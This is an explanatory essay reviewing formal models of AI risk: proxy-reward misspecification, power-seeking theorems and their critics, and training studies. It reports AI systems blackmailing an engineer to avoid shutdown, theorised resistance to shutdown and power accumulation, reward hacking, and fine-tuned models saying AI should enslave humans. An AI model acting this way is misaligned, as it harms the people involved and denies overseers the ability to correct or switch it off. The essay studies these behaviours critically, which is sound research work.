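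They prove that if humans regard no state as perfect and are not indifferent between all of them, a catastrophic function can pass the test once the permitted fraction reaches 1/|X|, where the agent may disagree with humans about one state. Only an exact copy of human values passes a stricter test. The catastrophic function matches human values except that it gives the worst state the top score of 1.

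Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans about three of the four states, but it ranks the crash highest. With twenty switches there are more than a million states, and the researchers would have to rule out a disagreement about even one of them. In a second version of the model, where the states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough, because a function that matches human values except for a spike at the worst state will pass if the spike is thin enough.

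The proofs show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose that training gets exactly one of the four railway states wrong, that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, and that the agent's value for it is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent then prefers the crash only if the error falls on the crash (a one in four chance) and the random value is above 0.9 (a one in ten chance), so the chance of catastrophe is one in 40. With a million states, a single worst state and a best state still worth 0.9, the chance falls to one in ten million. Adding states makes it harder to exclude every catastrophic function, but under this assumption about training errors it also makes a catastrophe less likely.

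However, real errors aren't randomly distributed. A system will see few train crashes in training, so its values may be least reliable there, and the true chance could be much higher. Estimating it would require knowing how training forms values. Cross and colleagues replace training with a filter that a value function either passes or fails, and nothing in their model makes one passing function more likely than another. They describe the spiked function as not particularly natural and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strong test. They acknowledge that calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a prior distribution over proxies, which they don't have. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but they think calculating a probability from this would still require further assumptions.

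The definition of catastrophe is a separate problem, because it requires the agent to end up in the worst state. Suppose training gets 1 per cent of a million states wrong, again at random. About a thousand of those ten thousand states will have agent values above 0.9. The agent will choose the one it values most, which amounts to choosing a state at random. Whether that is a disaster depends on what a typical state is like.

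Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a similar point against Cross and colleagues. They argue that an agent that seeks out the worst state is malicious, whereas the main worry in alignment is an agent whose goal has little to do with what people want. They measure harm on a scale between two reference points, the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent and the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, the second reference point would be a world of randomly chosen blocks. That world contains none of the buildings a player has spent years on, but it is also very unlikely to contain anything the player detests. An agent whose performance falls halfway from the first point to the second is 0.5-catastrophic. Unlike the scale that runs from the worst state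 to the best, this one does not count doing less than the best possible as a harm in itself.

### Errors in a reward learned from people

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method AI companies use to train language models. People compare a language model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by *KL divergence*, which is small when the two models give the same answers with similar probabilities. They hope the penalty will keep the language model to answers that the reward model can judge reliably.

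Whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes enormous mistakes. Suppose the probability that it overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. This is a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. The language model could then behave normally 99 times in 100 and otherwise give an answer that the reward model overrates by more than 1,000. This would raise its average reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gave an answer overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 times, its average reward would rise by as much, but the divergence would be only 0.0003.

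The reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks toward zero and the answers are no more useful than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although "catastrophic" here means only that the training has achieved nothing. With a *light-tailed* distribution, where large errors become rare much faster, the penalty doesn't shrink in this way. If the probability of an error above t is e^−t, the divergence is about 10 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and also independent of an answer's true quality, relaxing the penalty improves the answers without limit.

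They then tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text with exceptionally high rewards and found nothing that would have been worth the penalty. They think that even with heavy tails, training would more likely end with both a large reward and a large divergence, which leaves room for better answers.

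But earlier experiments had found that strong optimization against small reward models makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because a reward model's errors are not independent of answer quality, and the answers it overrates most tend to be bad. If they are right, the damage came from this dependence, which their reassuring theorem assumes away, and the heavy tails in their alarming theorem contributed little.

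### Mistaking a means for an end

The error in a proxy can also come from the way people give feedback. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant watching her may conclude that she likes the taste. It would then be confusing the *reward* of a state, which is how good the state is in itself, with its *value*, which includes the rewards it leads to later.

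They use a model with three states to show that a little of this confusion can be enough. In an example with illustrative numbers, an agent starts in a state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and returns it to the start. An agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 0.97 per turn.

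The intermediate step is one move away from the goal, so its value is high even though its reward is negative. Suppose the proxy is a mixture of reward and value. Once value makes up slightly more than 2 per cent of the mixture, the proxy is about 1 for each turn at the intermediate step, and the agent maximizes it by staying there for ever. The person then receives −1 on every turn, which is the worst average possible in this world. Below 2 per cent, the agent still goes to the goal.

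Unlike Cross and colleagues, Marklund and colleagues derive the bad proxy from a training method. A common way to learn rewards from human choices assumes that people judge only what happens in the sequences they compare. If people also consider where each sequence leads, and each sequence is a single move, the method learns value instead of reward, however much data it has.

Something similar happened in practice to an agent trained with a learned reward to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In the game, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it kept receiving reward for being close to success. This did no harm, and Marklund and colleagues expect that a company whose AI therapist got stuck in this way would notice and fix the problem. They state that their theorem covers only the three-state example. They think the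 danger is greatest when a goal is hard to reach repeatedly but an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

### Why theorists study the limit of optimization

All of these models explain how a catastrophe or failure could come about, much as the Hawk-Dove game explains how restraint could evolve. They show that a rising proxy score is not in itself evidence that things are going well, and that a proxy can be right almost everywhere and still be unsafe to maximize. Any guarantee has to come from something else, such as a bound on the possible harm, a restriction on optimization, or knowledge of how training errs. None of the models gives the probability of a disaster, and most of the theorems concern the limit in which the agent has optimized the proxy completely. Economists had the opposite problem with linearization, which failed far from the normal state.

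Neth concedes that such results don't show how quickly a proxy fails, but argues that it would be foolish to hope we die before it does. Neth also expects developers to keep increasing the amount of optimization in AI training. Cross and colleagues worry that a superintelligent system could reach extreme optimizing power without warning. They take their results as a reason to build systems that don't maximize, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of the available actions.

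In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give probably the best defence of such models. They accept that most known cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed reward have been harmless. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe and only a very competent agent causes a catastrophe, so the safety of weak systems would be poor evidence that strong ones are safe. A safety method may succeed in one experiment and fail under harder conditions, and they hope that a precise account of the mechanism will help researchers find methods that keep working.

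This is a good reason to study the limit, but it leaves open how close to the limit a system must come before it does serious harm. Marklund and colleagues find that the right restriction on an agent's capabilities prevents the catastrophe and produces something valuable. In Neth's example with a very low bound on beauty, an optimizer that wastes nothing brings true utility below zero only when the proxy is within 0.1 per cent of its maximum. The theorem holds whether or not any real system would get that close.

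## Theorems that optimal agents seek power

Unlike the proxy models, which start with an agent whose goal is wrong in some particular way, another group of theorems starts with no information about the agent's goal. These theorems grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis, according to which agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as survival or resources, because these help with almost any goal. For instance, a robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. If the thesis is true, an AI system might resist shutdown even though its developers made no identifiable mistake. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the thesis into a theorem.

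### Power as an average and "most" as a count

The agent in their model moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward in each. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s by averaging over many possible reward functions R:

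power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [the most the agent could earn from s under R − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between two end states and stay forever in the one it chooses, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three end states, its power is 3/4.

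These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the average includes only a reward function that rewards shutdown, shutdown has the highest power. To avoid choosing which to include, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action "tends to be optimal" if at least as many of these arrangements favour it as favour the alternative.

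Suppose an agent can end in shutdown or in one of three other states, A, B and C, and the four states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. In the first row below, shutdown has the highest reward. Each of the other rows swaps shutdown's reward in the first row with that of A, B or C.

| | Shutdown | A | B | C | Best state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting order | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
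| Swap with A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Swap with B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| Swap with C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | C |

Swapping shutdown with each of the other three outcomes turns every order that ranks shutdown first into three that don't, and no two swaps produce the same order. Shutdown is therefore best in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and staying on is best in the other 18. Any four distinct rewards give the same result.

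The general theorem applies to a choice between two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after the other, with the states renamed, then the action with more options tends to be optimal and to give the agent more power. Turner and colleagues also prove that an agent maximizing its long-run average reward tends not to settle in any particular state. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so such agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who walks into a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, but can still reach thousands of different endings by surviving.

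The paper's title suggests a slightly stronger claim than this. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an early correction, Turner describes a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. The student can still go to college after trade school. By the formula above, trade school has a power of 3/4 and college only 2/3. Yet if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal two times in three. Optimal agents don't always head for the most powerful state, because it may be a detour. Keeping options open can also be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that their theorem suggests a robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, since it can't undo the damage.

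### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave and can only do harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If ten harmless end states replace shutdown in the small example, while A, B and C remain, and all thirteen rewards are different, one of the harmless states is best in 10 of 13 cases. By the same reasoning that had agents avoiding shutdown, most agents will now choose to enter Dreamland.

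Thorstad thinks this puts defenders of the theorem in a difficult position. If they accept the result, developers can remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they reply that any sophisticated agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and shutdown being only one state is no reason to expect agents to avoid it.

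The count changes because reordering the rewards makes every state a separate candidate for the best one. If the ten harmless states always share a single reward, Dreamland is best in only one case in four, as shutdown was. The theorem was supposed to work without assumptions about which goals AI systems will have. A defender could plausibly say that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many patients recover, while few goals distinguish one sheep from another. But that argument relies on an assumption about the systems' goals.

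*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) discusses a case that shows the same sensitivity. Suppose that the player has five possible moves at the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, and that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If rewards are assigned to moves, climbing down is best in only a fifth of the reorderings, so most reward functions favour a fatal move. If rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a surviving player can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that choose by outcome more useful and more worrying. The result therefore depends on what the modeller chooses to permute before counting.

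### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad also objects that the theorem supports a different premise from the one the case for existential risk needs. In a leading version of that case, Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent will not always do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The case for existential risk requires agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

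Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Their model has only one agent. Shutdown is a state the agent can enter, and nobody is trying to put it there. They define power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales gains power whenever it becomes better able to save them.

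A tendency to avoid shutdown would still be a serious problem, because people expect to be able to switch off a machine that misbehaves. They would lose that protection even if the machine did not aim to rule anyone. But showing that the machine would disempower humans requires a model that includes people.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting permutations is little help in predicting how any actual agent will behave. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options produces many more permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

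Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although this may be hard. So they didn't present the 18 out of 24 as a probability, which would require assuming that every ordering is equally likely, much as the railway example in the previous section required an assumption about where training errors fall.

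*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes this neglect of designers as a general weakness of such theorems. It also argues that they treat agents inconsistently. The agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the theorems represent them with simple forms of reinforcement learning, which leave the agents little room to understand why they shouldn't.

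Thorstad's evidence that real systems understand moral reasons is less convincing. When asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, OpenAI's model GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that it could recognize the plan as wrong. But a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it, and Thorstad's 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation as separate questions. The refusal therefore doesn't show that power-seeking is unlikely. Thorstad's case is strongest as a claim about the burden of proof, since the theorems don't show that power-seeking is likely.

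### Ngo, Turner and the spherical cow

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a more basic objection in an online discussion with Turner, that it was a mistake to reason about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons best suited to reproductive success, and that a person who had it would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information. We learn nothing useful from this about how people behave. Conversely, Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the computer game StarCraft, but could still say with confidence that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

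Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, but conceded that those proofs cover only simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious tasks. His main defence was that optimal agents are an easier version of the real problem. He compared them to the spherical cow in the joke about physicists' simplifying assumptions, and argued that somebody who starts with a spherical cow and then asks which differences from a real cow matter is better off than somebody who refuses to think about spherical cows. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon altogether. In his version of the joke, the modeller could only make the cow spherical by giving it infinite weight, so the apparent prediction that it would roll downhill was really a prediction that the hill would fall into the cow.

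Turner made a better argument using an analogy to chess. He didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a game, but he was sure that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that most goals are easier for a system to achieve if it stays on, a highly capable system should see that too, even if its policy is far from optimal. This answers the objection about optimality fairly well, but the chess example works because everybody knows that Kasparov wants to win. Ngo's other point was that the goals a system learns may be very unlike the reward functions in the theorem. Training might be good at producing agents that follow rules but bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes.

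Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies. He called not listening "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the theorems gave some interesting insight into goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan, though not into optimal policies for a reward function.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, does argue that highly capable systems with broad misaligned goals will tend to seek power. Its argument depends on which goals training reinforces. A system whose goal is power might behave well while it expects supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high reward it earns could then strengthen that goal.

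### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and require only that it be *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown can be rearranged in n ways to produce settings that avoid it, with no duplicates, then at least n times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. In the four-state example n is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6. The original theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it.

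The theorem covers any agent that chooses among outcomes purely by their expected utility, even one that accepts the first outcome it considers good enough or deliberately picks the worst. So an agent built to aim for less than the maximum can still fall under the theorem.

The agent must still be competent. Turner and Tadepalli liken choosing a final outcome at random to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. An early deep-learning agent called DQN never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward could send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better and is probably much more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the tendency to seek power will grow as training methods improve. But the theorem counts settings without predicting which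 ones developers will choose, and it doesn't apply to every method. Turner has pointed out that a system trained to imitate people is biased towards what people do, and that nobody can redirect it simply by changing a utility function.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the model in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Training doesn't limit the rewards of the new states, so Krakovna and Kramar can permute these rewards freely and count goals as before. If there are n states that the agent could keep revisiting, at least n out of every n + 1 of the goals they consider lead it to avoid shutdown.

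The agent has to be patient enough for the revisits to matter. If a state is six moves away and the agent then stays there, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the visits worth 5.9 immediate visits, which is enough. With a discount factor of 0.7, they are worth only 0.56, less than a single visit to shutdown, so the state doesn't count towards n.

The result also assumes that rewards are never negative, and it can reverse without that assumption. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the reward of another state repeatedly. With the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 again, a discount factor of 0.9 and every state one move away, shutdown is never best. Even if the shutdown reward is 4, the agent can stay on and collect 3 repeatedly, which is worth 30. If 5 is subtracted from every reward, shutdown is best in all 24 orders, because collecting −4 once is better than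 collecting −1 repeatedly, which is worth −10. The subtraction would make no difference in Turner and colleagues' version, where the agent stays in the shutdown state for ever and keeps collecting its reward.

Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions and call for research on how likely they are to hold. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its behaviour. Unlike the original theorem, their model rules out goals that training would have exposed. But it still picks at random from the remaining goals, and Thorstad doubts the assumption of random selection.

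### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds that a rational agent with random desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to fears of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. The bias towards preserving desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

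In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get it.

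These two results don't depend on permuting states, so the Dreamland objection doesn't affect them. Additional options can't make the best available lottery worse, however the modeller divides up the world. The results also apply to survival if an agent that stays on can, by doing nothing, produce the same effects as one that has been destroyed. Tarsney admits that this condition is an idealization, which would fail, for example, if people reacted to an AI system's refusal to shut down.

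Most real choices close off some options while opening others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An agent that is easy to please assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth, while an agent that is hard to please assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest.

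| Expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that is easy to please | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Agent that is hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Which choice gives an agent more useful power depends on its goals, so nobody can predict what it will do without knowing something about those goals.

The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every goal is easier to achieve with such power, so most of these agents would be tempted to seek it unless their prospects were already good or the attempt had serious drawbacks. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can hope for near-absolute power.

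One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody is disempowered. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves the question of when that happens to future work, and does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

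## What models of ideal agents omit about training

The power-seeking theorems and most of the proxy models assume an agent that already has a goal and pursues it well. Real AI systems get their behaviour from training, and a trained system may pursue something other than the reward its developers used, or pursue nothing consistently. Researchers have observed both, along with failures that a model of an ideal agent cannot represent.

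### How a reward changes a system

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network produces answers or actions, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

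The algorithm can only reinforce actions the network tries. Suppose the greenhouse controller is a network that starts out watering dry soil 89.9 per cent of the time, waiting 10 per cent of the time and misting the probe 0.1 per cent of the time. If these probabilities stayed fixed, the chance that it would never try misting over 200 dry mornings would be about 82 per cent. The actual chance is higher, because each rewarded watering makes misting a little rarer. The optimal policy mists the probe every day and kills the crop, but the trained controller will most likely water the soil.

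In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective that training optimizes from any objective that the trained system itself pursues. Turner went further in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reinforcement learning would not by default produce agents that care about reward. For example, he would call an agent rewarded for getting pizza a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, which is different from giving the agent a goal. If someone shows the trained greenhouse controller how the nozzle works, it will switch to misting if it is a reward optimizer, but it has no reason to switch if it has only acquired a habit of watering dry soil.

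People disagree about how far this applies. Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, which prompted the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust the policy directly, as in the greenhouse. Some agents do choose their actions by predicted reward, comparing possible plans and picking the one with the highest prediction. Another forum post, *Two notions of a goal*, points out that a system can keep pursuing what it learned to pursue after training ends, but a new reward will not change it because its weights are fixed.

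### When two goals earn the same reward

If two goals produce the same behaviour in every training situation, training feedback can't favour one over the other. In goal misgeneralization, a system behaves well in training but pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right end.

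The reward function in this experiment was correct, so the proxy models do not apply. An ideal reward maximizer would have collected the coin wherever it was. A theorist could describe the agent as an ideal maximizer of a different goal (reaching the end of the level), but only after seeing what it did.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that training produces a system that satisfies its stated objective. They use a standard decomposition to show why this is almost certainly false. Take a network that identifies insects in photographs, with invented error rates:

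| Classifier | Errors on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 1% |
| Best that a network of this size can represent | 2% |
| Network that best fits the training photographs | 5% |
| Network that the training algorithm finds | 6% |

The first gap, of one point, is *approximation error*, which comes from the limited size of the network. The second, of three points, is *estimation error*, which comes from having only a sample of the world's photographs. The last, of one point, is *optimization error*, which comes from the training algorithm stopping short of the best fit. Maier and colleagues treat each gap as zero or positive, but the last can be negative, because stopping early can improve performance on new photographs. The total can't be negative, and it would be zero only if training had found a best possible classifier.

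Estimation error matters most for learned goals because it changes what the network learns to do. Many rules fit a finite set of training examples but fail on other cases. For example, if the insects in the training photographs nearly always sit on leaves, the network can score well by recognizing leaves, and it may then miss an insect on a bare table.

Maier and colleagues conclude that continued optimization is liable to make humans lose control of general-purpose AI systems, and that developers therefore need to limit it. This step is less well supported because it relies on instrumental convergence, for which they cite the theorem about optimal policies. If training does not produce maximizers of the stated objective, they need a separate reason to expect maximizers of some other objective. They suggest that agency arises from neural networks' tendency to find simple, general solutions,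 but acknowledge that researchers only partly understand how.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it misaligned in other contexts. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. When asked questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker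 models. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, except that the user now asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, so they suspect that the intent implied by the training data matters, not only the code itself.

A model of an ideal reward maximizer can represent almost none of this. If the fine-tuned system maximizes a reward for insecure code, its answers to other questions don't affect the reward, so every answer is optimal and the model can't predict which ones the system will give. The model also can't explain why the two training sets have different effects, since both reward the same code. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed", which distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization.

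One possible explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share a cause inside the network. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found a single direction in a model's internal activity that made up to 50 per cent of responses misaligned when added to a well-behaved model. Removing it from a misaligned model removed the behaviour. A second experiment suggests that changing internal activity in this way only partly reverses the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Pushing its internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another.

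Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, which makes them hard to test against one another. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and scored each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways, so readers can predict little about what a model will do from a single figure such as 20 per cent.

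Their list of known triggers includes reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole to get a high score. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can lead to wider misalignment when it happens in the kind of reinforcement learning used for real products. The proxy models predict that an ideal reward maximizer would exploit the loophole too, but they don't connect cheating on one task with misconduct on another.

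### Training on reasons as well as actions

Ideal-agent models seem to explain another well-known failure better. In 2025, Anthropic tested AI systems from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One system reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning because it could not serve its assigned goal afterward, which is the reasoning the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

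*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude models did this and how to stop them. At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

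They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI refuses to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
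| AI refuses and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The AI refuses in every example behind the 15 per cent and 3 per cent figures, so a reward function that scores only actions would treat the two sets as equal. The difference in rates came from the explanations. The advice examples never put the AI itself in a dilemma, yet they matched the effect of 28 times as much text about situations like the test. The rate rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude's character.

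In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. An ideal-agent model can represent the blackmail, but not the effect of the AI's name or of training on fiction, since neither changes the available actions or their rewards.

Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on a broader automated audit, whereas the advice examples improved results on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking where training rewards it, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't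 test.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Ideal agents fail in a consistent way. Unless several actions are equally good, an agent that maximizes the wrong goal does the same wrong thing each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far real models behave like this by splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a system's average squared error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a thermostat should keep a room at 20 degrees but the room is always at 23, the average squared error is 9 and all of it is bias, so the error-incoherence is 0. If the room instead spends half its time at 17 and half at 23, the average squared error is still 9, but the average temperature is correct. All the error is then variance, and the error-incoherence is 1.

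Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the pattern isn't simply due to hard questions taking longer. The researchers expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

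A model that describes only ideal maximizers would leave out these errors. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 6 to 0.8 and variance from 4 to 1.2, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Most of the tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't believe that training had rewarded the wrong thing in any of them. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. Their results are evidence against assuming that capable systems act consistently on long tasks, but they don't test what happens when the reward is wrong, which is the subject of the proxy models.

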